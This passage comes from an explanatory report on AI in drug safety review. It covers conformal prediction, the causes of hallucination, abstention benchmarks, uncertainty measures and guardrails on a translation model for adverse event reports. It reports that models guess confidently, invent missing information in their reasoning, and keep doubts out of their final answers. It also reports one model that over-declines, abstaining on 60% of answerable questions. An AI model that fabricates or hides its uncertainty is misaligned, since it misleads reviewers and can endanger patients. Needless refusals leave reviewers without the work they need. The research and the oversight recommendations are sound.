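They also examined which compounds would get no prediction if the model abstained on the widest ranges. The conformal step widens every range by the same amount, so it does not change their order. Compared with a random selection, the 10% of compounds with the widest ranges included 1.25 times as many highly novel compounds and 1.73 times as many compounds whose closest relatives in the training data had widely differing values. The two properties overlap, and Srivastava and Kassetty tested only one type of model, but the result suggests that a guarantee does not direct abstention towards novel cases.

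Jeliazkova and colleagues added a conformal step to more than 100 existing toxicity and chemistry models. For the models that predict numbers, the predicted ranges contained the true value for 88.8% of compounds with a low applicability domain score and 99.2% of those with a high score. The guaranteed rate was 90%. These figures include compounds from the models' own training data, which probably inflates them. They then applied 44 models to about 500,000 chemicals in a US government inventory, and half of the predictions fell into the lowest domain category. The ranges in that category were wide, as they should be, but without measured values nobody could check whether they were wide enough.

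### Reweighting for a known shift

If a developer knows how the new compounds differ from the calibration set, the method can give more weight to the calibration compounds that resemble them. Tibshirani and colleagues use the ratio of how common an input is among new cases to how common it is among calibration cases:

*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)

The *p*-value then adds up weights instead of counting compounds:

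*p* = (total weight of calibration scores ≥ *s*, plus *w*_new) / (total weight of all calibration compounds, plus *w*_new)

Suppose 100 toxic calibration compounds include 80 small molecules and 20 peptides, but half of the new toxic compounds are peptides. Each small molecule gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each peptide gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. A new peptide has a score for "toxic" that only two calibration compounds, both peptides, match. Without weights, the *p*-value is 3/101, or 0.03, and the method rejects "toxic" at the 5% level. With weights, the *p*-value is 7.5/102.5, or 0.07, and "toxic" stays in the prediction set.

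In an experiment on aircraft wing noise, Tibshirani and colleagues predicted ranges that were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When the test inputs were distributed differently from the training inputs, only 82.2% of the ranges did. Weighting the data with the correct weights for this shift raised the figure to 90.8%. Weights estimated from the data worked about as well, but the experiment had only five input variables, and a molecule can have thousands.

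Reweighting reduces the effective sample size because a few heavily weighted compounds largely determine the result. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the peptide example, the 100 compounds have an effective sample size of 64. If the list had contained only one peptide, it would have been about 4.

If the old data contain no peptides, *p*_old is zero for every peptide and the weight is infinite. The mathematical guarantee excludes this case because reweighting small molecules cannot show how the model errs on peptides. Software may hide the problem, however. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated some weights with a classifier that distinguished old cases from new ones. In about 2% of cases, it gave a 100% probability that the input was new, which made the weight infinite, so they capped the probability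 at 99%. The cap allowed the calculation to finish but did not supply the missing data.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) tested reweighting on molecules far from the centre of each dataset. It measured the average gap, in percentage points, between the promised and observed coverage of the true answer. In one version, the method declined the half of the test molecules with the least support in the calibration data.

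| Data | No correction | Reweighted | Reweighted, half declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 toxicity tests | 40.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Ames test | 16.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Effect on a heart ion channel | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Entry into the brain | 42.4 | 31.9 | 21.3 |

Reweighting almost closed the gap for Tox21 but left most of it for entry into the brain, even after the method declined to make predictions for half of the molecules. A simpler way of estimating the weights widened the gap for HIV to 29.7 points. Laghuvarapu and colleagues fixed the declined share in advance. In a drug review, declining a fixed share would send many familiar products to experts in one year and let unfamiliar ones through in another.

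Reweighting also cannot correct for concept shift, such as the higher risk after Drug A's reformulation.

### When there are only a handful of precedents

With *n* calibration cases for a label, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the method needs at least 19 cases to reject that label at the 5% level. For one hormone receptor test, the middle part of Tox21 contained only three toxic compounds. The *p*-value for "toxic" therefore could not fall below 0.25, and the method could not rule out that label even at the 20% level.

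Suppose a developer has 30 earlier AAV products for calibration, 4 of which caused severe liver injury. The *p*-value for "injury" cannot fall below 1/5, while the one for "no injury" can fall to 1/27, or about 0.04. At the 5% level, the method can return "injury" or both labels, but never "no injury" alone. That is reasonable with so few cases, but experts would have to examine every product because the method could not clear any. The developer would also need other AAV products to train the model.

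Adding 2,000 small molecules to the calibration set would produce more single-label predictions, but the guarantee would mainly apply to small molecules. Recalibration worked for Tox21, but it requires known outcomes for products like the new one. If the new product is the first therapy of its kind, there are no such outcomes until patients have received it.

Even the 30 AAV products support a guarantee only if the next product is exchangeable with them. Experts would have reason to doubt this if the next product had a redesigned protein shell or a tenfold higher dose, but the *p*-value would not reflect that doubt.

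## Language models that should decline to answer

Conformal prediction works with a fixed list of labels or a range of numbers, but most questions reviewers type into an assistant like Elsa have open-ended answers. A language model can instead abstain in words, for example by writing that the submission contains no data on the point. In published tests, models often give a definite answer when they should abstain, and some methods that make them more accurate also make this error more common.

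### Why training produces guesses

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it using example answers, human ratings and automatic scoring (post-training). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces false statements and that post-training does too little to remove them.

Their proof for pretraining compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and a classifier has to separate them. Any language model can do this job by accepting each statement whose probability under the model is above a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that:

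generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. The last two terms are usually small after pretraining, so if the model misclassifies 15% of the statements, at least about 30% of the statements it generates will be false. A model that cannot separate true statements from false ones gives many false statements a substantial probability, so it generates some of them.

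Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest to tell from errors. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Statisticians use the share of items that occur once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

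Drug applications contain many facts that cannot be inferred from a general rule and may appear in only one document, such as the number of patients whose liver enzymes rose at one dose in a small trial.

### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know". However, developers compete on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

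Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. If the score is the number of correct answers, the second model scores higher, 76 to 70, although it makes 24 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining scores 0. For a model whose confidence *c* is accurate, the expected score of an answer is:

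*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2 points for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it does better to abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6.

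| Confidence in the answer | Right-or-wrong grading | Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | Threshold 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |

With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed in the example above would score 4 (76 − 72), and the model that abstained would still score 70.

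Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and the user. A regulator that has written down a context of use is better placed to judge the harm. It could accept a confidence threshold of 50% when a tool suggests which document to open, but require far more than 90% when the tool states that nobody died in a trial.

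### Is grading the main cause?

*Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The title attributes hallucinations to grading, but there are several reasons to doubt that grading is the main cause.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, before anyone has graded its answers. In a later paper, Kalai, Vempala and colleagues accept this for pretrained models but deny that it makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise returns "I don't know", would never hallucinate. On this view, false statements originate in pretraining and survive post-training because of how models are graded.

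The evidence for the claim about post-training is also indirect. The 2025 paper proves that guessing scores better than abstaining and counts the benchmarks that reward it, but includes no experiment comparing the same model trained under two grading rules. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came closer by measuring abstention after each post-training stage of Tülu 3, a series of openly released models. Abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, as expected from the argument. But on questions that lacked necessary context, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, in which the model only imitates example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples contained few such questions. If so, part of the problem comes from the choice of examples, which a new scoring rule would not fix.

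Models also make errors for reasons other than guessing. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that reasons step by step counted correctly. Models also repeat mistakes from their training texts. A penalty discourages such answers only if the model has low confidence in them. If a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer about a new vector, it will give that answer at every threshold in the table above.

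### Unanswerable questions and reasoning models

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, as well as answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues sort them into six scenarios, each shown here with an invented example from drug review:

- **Answer unknown:** Will the effect of this gene therapy last for thirty years?
- **False premise:** Why did the sponsor stop the trial early? (It did not.)
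- **Stale:** How many gene therapies has the FDA approved? (The number has changed since the model's training.)
- **Subjective:** Is a 2% risk of liver failure acceptable for this disease?
- **Underspecified context:** What total dose did patient 7 receive? (The file gives the dose per kilogram but not the weight.)
- **Underspecified intent:** Is it safe? (The application covers two products.)

A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out what was missing or answered only the part that had an answer. A small language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models are not reliable.

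The researchers tested 20 models from early 2025 or before, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly all, on one set of questions with unknown answers, to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Among versions of Meta's Llama with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on how often they abstained.

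Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before the final answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where this training improves accuracy. Letting one of the reasoning models write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering, instead of 512, raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for o1 were mixed.

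The models' intermediate steps often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. The models also made up information they lacked and then calculated with it. A reviewer who reads only the final answer would not see the doubts or know that some information was made up. Displaying the steps helps only partly, because when the researchers counted doubts in the steps as abstentions, they also wrongly flagged more answerable questions.

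A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives with every question. One that described when the model should not answer improved abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals. An agency could easily add such a prompt to its assistant, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

### Medical questions with a missing fact

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested language models on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from US medical licensing exams and half from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They made four versions of each question:

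1. the original;
2. the original with an extra option to abstain;
3. the question without its most important fact;
4. the question without that fact, but with the option to abstain.

A language model chose which fact to remove. People checked its choices in 49 of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was the right response to 38.

The table shows results for the licensing questions when the models answered without worked examples or written reasoning. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention lowers it just as a wrong answer does.

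| Model | Accuracy, original question | Accuracy with option to abstain | Abstained, complete question | Accuracy, fact missing, with option to abstain | Abstained, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 80% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 66% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 69% | 3% | 53% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 67% | 1% | 52% | 3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53% | 50% | 1% | 41% | 1% |
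| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 55% | 13% | 40% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | 38% | 25% | 49% |

GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model and, like the other GPT models, reportedly never abstained in any setting. It still answered 65% of the questions correctly without the key fact, but it got the rest wrong and gave no warning. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, almost never abstained either.

The design probably made abstention look rarer than it would be with better instructions. The prompt told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, which resembles the exam conditions that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The zeros for the GPT models are also slightly suspect, because the results list 0% even for question versions with no option to abstain. But the human check is consistent with the main results. The Qwen models abstained on 5 (13%)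 of the 38 questions where abstaining was right.

Machcha and colleagues also calculated a conformal set for each question, meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. The sets grew when the researchers added an option to abstain, and they interpret this as greater uncertainty. Part of the growth may come from the extra option itself, because a question with six options allows larger sets than one with five. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering made them abstain slightly less often, which agrees with the AbstentionBench results.

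Neither study includes a model released in 2026, but the website Live in the Future reports a result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded until then, 57%, but a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. If that rate refers to the questions it did not get right, it answered about 38 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined only about 5. The result suggests that, as of spring 2026, higher accuracy had not stopped models from answering when they should decline. However, the report is second-hand and covers one model, and the test covers general knowledge rather than submissions, so the result cannot show how the version of Gemini behind Elsa behaves.

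### Four ways to measure a model's uncertainty

If a model does not abstain on its own, developers can measure its uncertainty and make the system decline above a certain level.

**Stated confidence.** The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any product, but the reply is also generated text and can be wrong. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Shankar, Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT on questions from the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. ChatGPT's clinical reasoning was about as accurate as a coin toss, yet it often expressed high confidence whether or not it was right.

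A language model calculates a probability for every token it writes, and developers can combine these into a score for the whole answer. The score mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may divide its probability among "three months", "12 weeks" and "a quarter of a year". Each phrase then gets a low probability, even though all three mean practically the same thing. Post-training can also distort the probabilities. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Some suppliers don't reveal the probabilities, as Machcha and colleagues found with OpenAI's reasoning models.

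**Semantic entropy.** This method removes the effect of wording. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose a reviewer asks how long patients need liver tests, and the software collects ten answers. Five mean three months, three mean six months and two mean a year. The entropy is about 1.5 bits. If all ten mean three months, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. Shankar and colleagues cite a study in which semantic entropy identified unreliable answers about obstetrics and gynaecology better than perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities. But semantic entropy takes more time and computing power, because the model has to answer every question several times.

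**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question. Developers train the probe on questions with known outcomes to predict whether an answer will be right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but their answers don't reflect this. A probe could use that information. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a commercial model may not have. Developers would also have to retrain it after a switch such as the one from Claude to Gemini. And since it learns from labelled examples, it may fail on a new kind of product, just as image detectors tuned on known outliers can fail on others.

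Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose random guesses but not consistent errors. For Kalai's birthday, three attempts gave three different dates, an entropy of 1.6 bits, so the disagreement would have exposed the guess. For the count of Ds, if eight of the ten answers had been 2 and two had been 3, the entropy would have been only 0.7 bits, even though every answer was wrong. If all ten had been 2, the entropy would have been 0, the same as for a correct answer given ten times.

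Stated confidence and token probabilities can fail on the same question, because they too depend on what the model has learned. A probe can detect a consistent error only if its training examples included similar ones. In drug review, such errors are likely whenever a strong precedent exists. If hundreds of documents about older vectors recommend three months of liver tests, a model can recommend three months for a new vector every time it is asked.

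### When the search finds a precedent that does not apply

Retrieval should help with facts that appear only once in the training data, since the model can read them in a document instead of recalling them. Kalai and colleagues agree that it reduces hallucinations. But their argument about grading also applies to models with a search tool, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

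As with Elsa, the search software usually returns the passages closest to the question, whether or not any of them answers it.

A document that almost applies can hide the model's uncertainty. Without any documents, ten answers about liver tests for a new vector might range from three months to a year. Given the guidance for older vectors, the model may answer "three months" all ten times, and the semantic entropy falls to 0. Developers could compare the semantic entropy with and without the guidance. A large drop would show that the apparent certainty comes entirely from the retrieved passage, and a person could then check whether that passage covers the product.

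AbstentionBench suggests that the model will not reliably do this check itself. Several of its datasets contain questions about a text that lacks the answer, and questions with insufficient context were among the hardest for the models. For three other datasets, the researchers created such questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a problem. Even then, reasoning models often made up the deleted text.

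Shankar and colleagues designed a filter to stop unsuitable questions before the model writes anything. The filter is for an assistant that answers questions about women's health from clinical guidelines. Its developers can list what the guidelines cover, so "out of scope" has a clearer meaning than it does for a general assistant. The researchers generated 2.6 million questions from the guidelines and selected 100,000 representative ones as examples of what the assistant should answer.

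The test used two kinds of questions that the model should decline. The easy ones came from public collections on general knowledge and other medical subjects. For the hard ones, a language model rewrote in-scope questions for another specialty but kept their structure and purpose. For example, it replaced "uterus" with "prostate" and a blood marker for ovarian cancer with one for prostate cancer.

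The filter converts each question into an embedding and calculates an energy score, which training makes low for in-scope questions and high for out-of-scope ones. On the hard questions it achieved an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.950 for a softmax classifier and 0.855 for a nearest-neighbour method, which measures similarity to the closest known questions. The average of its two error rates, for questions it wrongly declined and questions it wrongly let through, was 7.3%, compared with 10.2% for the softmax classifier and more than 42% for the nearest-neighbour method.

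The nearest-neighbour method did best on the easy questions, with an AUROC above 0.998, but did poorly on the hard ones. A question about the prostate, for example, can lie very close to one about the uterus. This matters for document search, which relies on similar comparisons.

The energy filter performed only modestly better than softmax, and both depended on training with the right kind of example. When the researchers left the hard questions out of training, the softmax classifier's AUROC on them fell to 0.586, barely better than chance. The good scores therefore hold for questions generated by a known procedure, and a new therapy may be unfamiliar in some other way. The filter also processes only the question, so if the guidelines cover AAV vectors in general, a question about a new one may pass as in scope even though none of the documents answers it. Shankar and colleagues recommend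 abstaining unless the retrieved evidence is specific enough, but their experiment did not test that second step.

### The cost of declining too often

A tool that declines most questions makes few errors but saves little work. Machcha and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B to reason step by step through unaltered licensing questions. Without the option to abstain, it answered 53% correctly. With the option, it abstained on 60%, and its accuracy over all the questions fell to 27%.

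Out of 100 questions, the model went from 53 right and 47 wrong to 27 right, 13 wrong and 60 declined. It avoided 34 wrong answers and gave up 26 correct ones. It was right on 68% of the questions it still answered, up from 53%, so it chose which questions to decline better than random. But someone would have to deal with the other 60, and in drug review that person might be a gene therapy specialist with little time.

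Abstention was also a poor indicator of whether a fact was missing. When the researchers removed the key fact, the abstention rate rose only from 60% to 71%. A reviewer could hardly tell from an abstention whether the file was incomplete, and might start to ignore the message. Adding four worked examples to the prompt, none of which had abstention as the right answer, cut the rate on complete questions from 60% to 17%. A small change to the prompt can thus turn a tool that declines too often into one that rarely declines.

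Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a 1-point penalty, the option to abstain raises the model's score on 100 questions from 6 to 14. With a 3-point penalty, it raises the score from −88 to −12, which is still below the 0 points a tool would score by declining every question. An agency that judged its assistant by this score alone could choose a tool that never answers, so it would also have to set a minimum coverage.

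## Checks on a language model that reads adverse event reports

A language model that rarely abstains on its own may still be safe to use if other software checks its input and output. Researchers from Harvard and the drug company GSK built three such checks around a model that translates adverse event reports. The checks look for documents that are not reports, for wrong names and for uncertain wording, but a report of an entirely new harm can pass all three.

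### How reports reveal a new harm

When a doctor or patient suspects that a medicine caused harm and tells the manufacturer or a regulator, staff record the case as an individual case safety report. A valid report needs an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected product. Other details, such as the dose and the dates, are often missing or contradictory.

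Safety staff read these reports for signs of a new link between a product and a harm, which they call a signal. They also search the whole database for combinations that occur more often than expected. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the product that mention the reaction, *b* is the number that do not, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other products. Suppose 4 of the 50 reports on a new gene therapy called Toravec (an invented name) mention hearing loss, as do 2,000 of the million reports on other products. The ratio is 8% divided by 0.2%, or 40, so staff would look for other explanations and further evidence.

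If translation errors turn three of the four cases into dizziness, the ratio falls to 10 and depends on a single report. Screening rules often require at least three reports, so the signal would disappear. For a popular painkiller with thousands of reports, three bad translations would hardly matter.

### Turning Japanese reports into English narratives

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on about 131,000 reports from GSK's safety database, which holds more than 4 million cases. The reports were in Japanese, Spanish, French and German, each paired with an English version from a contractor. The model receives the form's fields and free text and writes an English narrative for safety staff. GSK paid for the work. The results below come from the preprint; a journal version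 appeared in *Scientific Reports* in July 2025.

Drug safety experts rated 210 narratives that the model had translated from Japanese and judged only 73 (35%) clinically accurate. A reaction or its outcome was wrong or missing in 149 narratives, dates or times were wrong in 135, and drug names or other drug information were wrong in 127. The preprint's text gives slightly lower percentages than its tables, for example 66% instead of 71% for reactions. The sample favoured serious cases, which may be harder to translate than average. The model was also small by current standards, so a newer one would probably do better.

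Bilingual experts found that only 125 of the contractor's 210 translations (60%) adequately captured the meaning of the Japanese original. The model had learned from translations of this kind, so some of its errors may come from them.

### Does the document look like a report?

The input check runs before the model translates anything. The software averages the model's token embeddings into one embedding for the document, then measures its distance to the nearest embeddings of reports from the training data. A large distance suggests that the document is not an adverse event report.

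Hakim and colleagues call this a soft guardrail because it produces a score instead of a verdict. The company chooses the threshold and decides whether to discard a document with a high score or only flag it for a person. The preprint gives no numerical threshold. As with Elsa, a company that replaced the model would have to set the threshold again.

The test used 80 texts from the training and validation data and 25 documents that did not belong: 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles, 7 fake case reports in a similar format, 2 unrelated Japanese texts and 2 texts in other languages. The AUROC was 0.80. The preprint also reports that the distance separated all but three of the 25 from the real reports. These results are hard to reconcile, because if 22 of the 25 had scored higher than every real report, the AUROC would have been at least 0.88.

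An AUROC of 0.80 is modest for a test that consists mostly of encyclopedia articles. The fake reports were the hardest part because they resemble real ones, but their results were not reported separately. The test also included no real reports on an unfamiliar kind of product.

Automatically discarding reports flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD) would be risky in drug safety, because the strangest genuine report in the database could be the first description of a new harm. In most other uses of OOD detection, little is lost by rejecting a strange input.

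### Comparing names

After translation, the software searches the Japanese and English texts for drug names from GSK's dictionary and for reactions from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary with about 28,000 main terms. If a drug or reaction appears in one text but has no counterpart in the other, the model may have mistranslated or invented it. This check is a hard guardrail, so the software holds the narrative out of normal processing until a person or another program resolves the mismatch.

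The researchers designed the comparison to prevent invented drug names, which they class as a "never event". In a random sample of 20 of the 210 cases, the comparison caught every drug name that reviewers had identified as invented. The abstract describes the checks as eliminating key errors, but 20 cases are too few to support that claim. Even if each case had contained one invented name, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

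The comparison works less well for reactions. Many cases had a large share of unmatched reaction terms even when the researchers compared the Japanese reports with the contractor's translations. The researchers suggest that reaction names contain more ordinary words, which makes them harder to match. A hard stop on every unmatched reaction would therefore hold back many acceptable narratives. The preprint does not report how many, so a company could not use it to estimate the extra work.

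Some drug errors also get through. If a narrative spells a drug correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another, the correct spelling produces a match and the misspelling remains. The comparison also does not cover what the text says about each drug, so it cannot detect a narrative that attributes the event to the wrong one.

### Marking uncertain words

The last check highlights words for the reader but does not block anything. For each token in the narrative, the software calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities over all possible tokens. It then highlights the most uncertain 10% of the narrative, with stronger colours for the top 5% and 1%.

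Because these cut-offs are relative, about a tenth of every narrative is highlighted, however good or bad the translation. A reader therefore cannot use the amount of highlighting to judge whether the narrative as a whole is reliable.

In three of nine statistical comparisons, the better narratives had significantly higher average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is the opposite of what a check for poor narratives would need. The other six comparisons found no significant difference. A company that sent the most uncertain narratives to experts would have sent them some of the better ones.

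Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may be more confident about the cases it gets wrong. Another possible reason is repetition, since experts found repeated information in some narratives and a model that has begun to repeat itself can predict the next word easily. The preprint shows the highlighting on one example, but it does not measure how often highlighted words were wrong or whether the highlighting helped readers find more errors.

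### One report on a new gene therapy

Suppose a hospital in Osaka reports that a nine-year-old boy lost his hearing six weeks after receiving Toravec for a heart disease. He was also taking prednisolone, a common steroid. Nobody has previously reported hearing loss after this kind of therapy.

The report would almost certainly pass the input check. It has the usual fields and ordinary medical language, and the database contains many reports of hearing loss after other drugs. Averaging also makes the unusual part harder to detect. If 6 of the report's 400 tokens describe the hearing loss, they make up 1.5% of the average. Passing the report is the correct result, since the document is a genuine report. What happens next depends on the translation.

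| English narrative | Comparison of names | Marking of uncertain words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but the dictionary lacks the Japanese spelling of Toravec | Stops it for the wrong reason | Marks about a tenth of the text |
| Names an older gene therapy instead of Toravec | Stops it if the older name is in the dictionary | May mark the wrong name |
| Misspells Toravec, which is not in the dictionary yet | Finds nothing | May mark the misspelling |
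| Leaves out the hearing loss | Stops it if the dictionary has the Japanese term | Cannot mark missing words |
| Blames prednisolone for the hearing loss | Finds nothing | May mark "prednisolone" |

In the first row, the software finds "Toravec" only in the English text and flags it as possibly invented. A reviewer finds the name in the Japanese original and approves the narrative. The false alarm brings an unusual report to a person's attention, but that person is only checking the name. Once someone adds the Japanese spelling to the dictionary, the software no longer flags later reports on Toravec, even though nobody understands the hearing loss any better.

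Signal detection, rather than any of the three checks, compares the hearing loss with what is known about Toravec. It can succeed only if the hearing loss and the right product are still in the English text.

### What CIOMS recommends

*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) gives recommendations for systems like this one. It is the final report of a Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) working group of regulators, companies and academics. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drug safety. The working group cites the journal version of the GSK study as an example of guardrails against hallucinations.

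CIOMS distinguishes a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors a system that works by itself. People should also stay in command, which includes deciding not to use a system. A company that runs a major process with nobody in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment. Oversight should match the system's risk, which a company could rate with the FDA's method for sponsors' models. The CIOMS working group gives a novel substance as an example of a high-risk context, so reports on Toravec would need close human review whatever the results of the three checks.

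Companies may begin with a high share of human review and reduce it if the system performs well. If a seriousness classifier starts to miss serious cases, staff could review every case it labels non-serious until they have found the cause. Gradually reducing review carries a risk for unfamiliar products. A company may cut its checks after two good years with vaccines and tablets, shortly before the first reports on a gene therapy arrive. The record from those years would be accurate, but it would not show how well the system handles gene therapy reports.

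Good performance also makes checking harder, because people overlook rare errors more often than frequent ones. A reviewer who finds a mistake in only one of every 500 narratives may stop looking. CIOMS suggests inserting simulated errors during training to counter this. It also warns that hallucinations can be coherent enough to deceive the person checking them.

The working group's main concern about rare events is that tests can be misleading. A random sample may contain almost no examples of a rare event, so developers often add more. Suppose a program finds 90% of relevant reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a test set where half the reports are relevant, about 95% of its flags are correct. In a database where 1 report in 1,000 is relevant, 100,000 reports produce 90 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. The test may also overstate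 the share of relevant reports the program finds if developers added examples that were easy to locate.

For signal detection, CIOMS prefers testing on historical signals to testing on well-known reactions already on the label, because their reporting patterns differ. It also warns against testing on the same drugs and reactions that the developers used for training if the system will later handle others. There is little experience so far with testing people and AI together in this field, although most systems depend on that combination.

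### Tests on rare and unlabelled harms

*Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents* (2025) criticises earlier work on clinical notes for using performance measures that do not suit rare events. For example, if 1 passage in 100 describes an adverse event, a model that never finds one is still 99% accurate. The paper also says that nobody had validated the earlier models on outside data.

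*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ChatGPT and Gemini could assess whether COVID-19 vaccination had caused the heart inflammation described in case reports. This link was widely known by 2025, so a model could have recalled it from its training texts. A good result would therefore not show that a model can recognise a link nobody has written about.

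Evidence with known dates allows a better test. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) describes a collection, built with the help of a language model, for assessing signal detection methods. If testers know when a reaction was first recognised, they can give a method only the reports from before that date and see whether it finds the reaction. Testing a language model this way still requires care, because the model may have learned about the reaction from later texts.

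*Confident but unsupported*, an audit of language models on drug-induced liver injury, warns that a model may treat the absence of retrieved evidence as reassurance. If a reviewer asked a model that assesses reports whether Toravec can cause hearing loss, a search would find no earlier cases, because the boy in Osaka is the first. The model might wrongly take that as evidence that it can't.

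## Gene therapies: what a warning system would have to notice

The boy in Osaka is fictional, but real gene therapies have caused deaths and cancers in patients for whom there was little earlier experience. We can use their history to test a novelty flag by asking whether the facts already public at each decision could have supported a warning. The FDA approved the two most relevant products, Skysona and Elevidys, before Elsa existed, and people made the decisions.

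### Adding a gene or editing one

Developers make an AAV vector by replacing the virus's genes with a working gene and a stretch of DNA that controls where the gene is active. After an infusion into a vein, cells take up the vector and its DNA reaches the nucleus. Most of the DNA stays there as small rings, separate from the chromosomes, and the cell uses it to make the missing protein. Muscle cells rarely divide, so they can keep the rings for years. The liver takes up much of the vector even when muscle is the target. The immune system may then attack the liver cells, so doctors give steroids around the time of treatment.

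An integrating vector inserts the gene into a cell's chromosomes. Doctors collect the patient's blood-forming stem cells, add the gene in a laboratory, give the patient chemotherapy and then return the cells. All descendants of a treated cell inherit the gene, so the method suits blood, where cells divide constantly. But the vector inserts itself at different places in different cells. If it inserts itself near a gene that promotes growth, it can switch that gene on and start a cancer.

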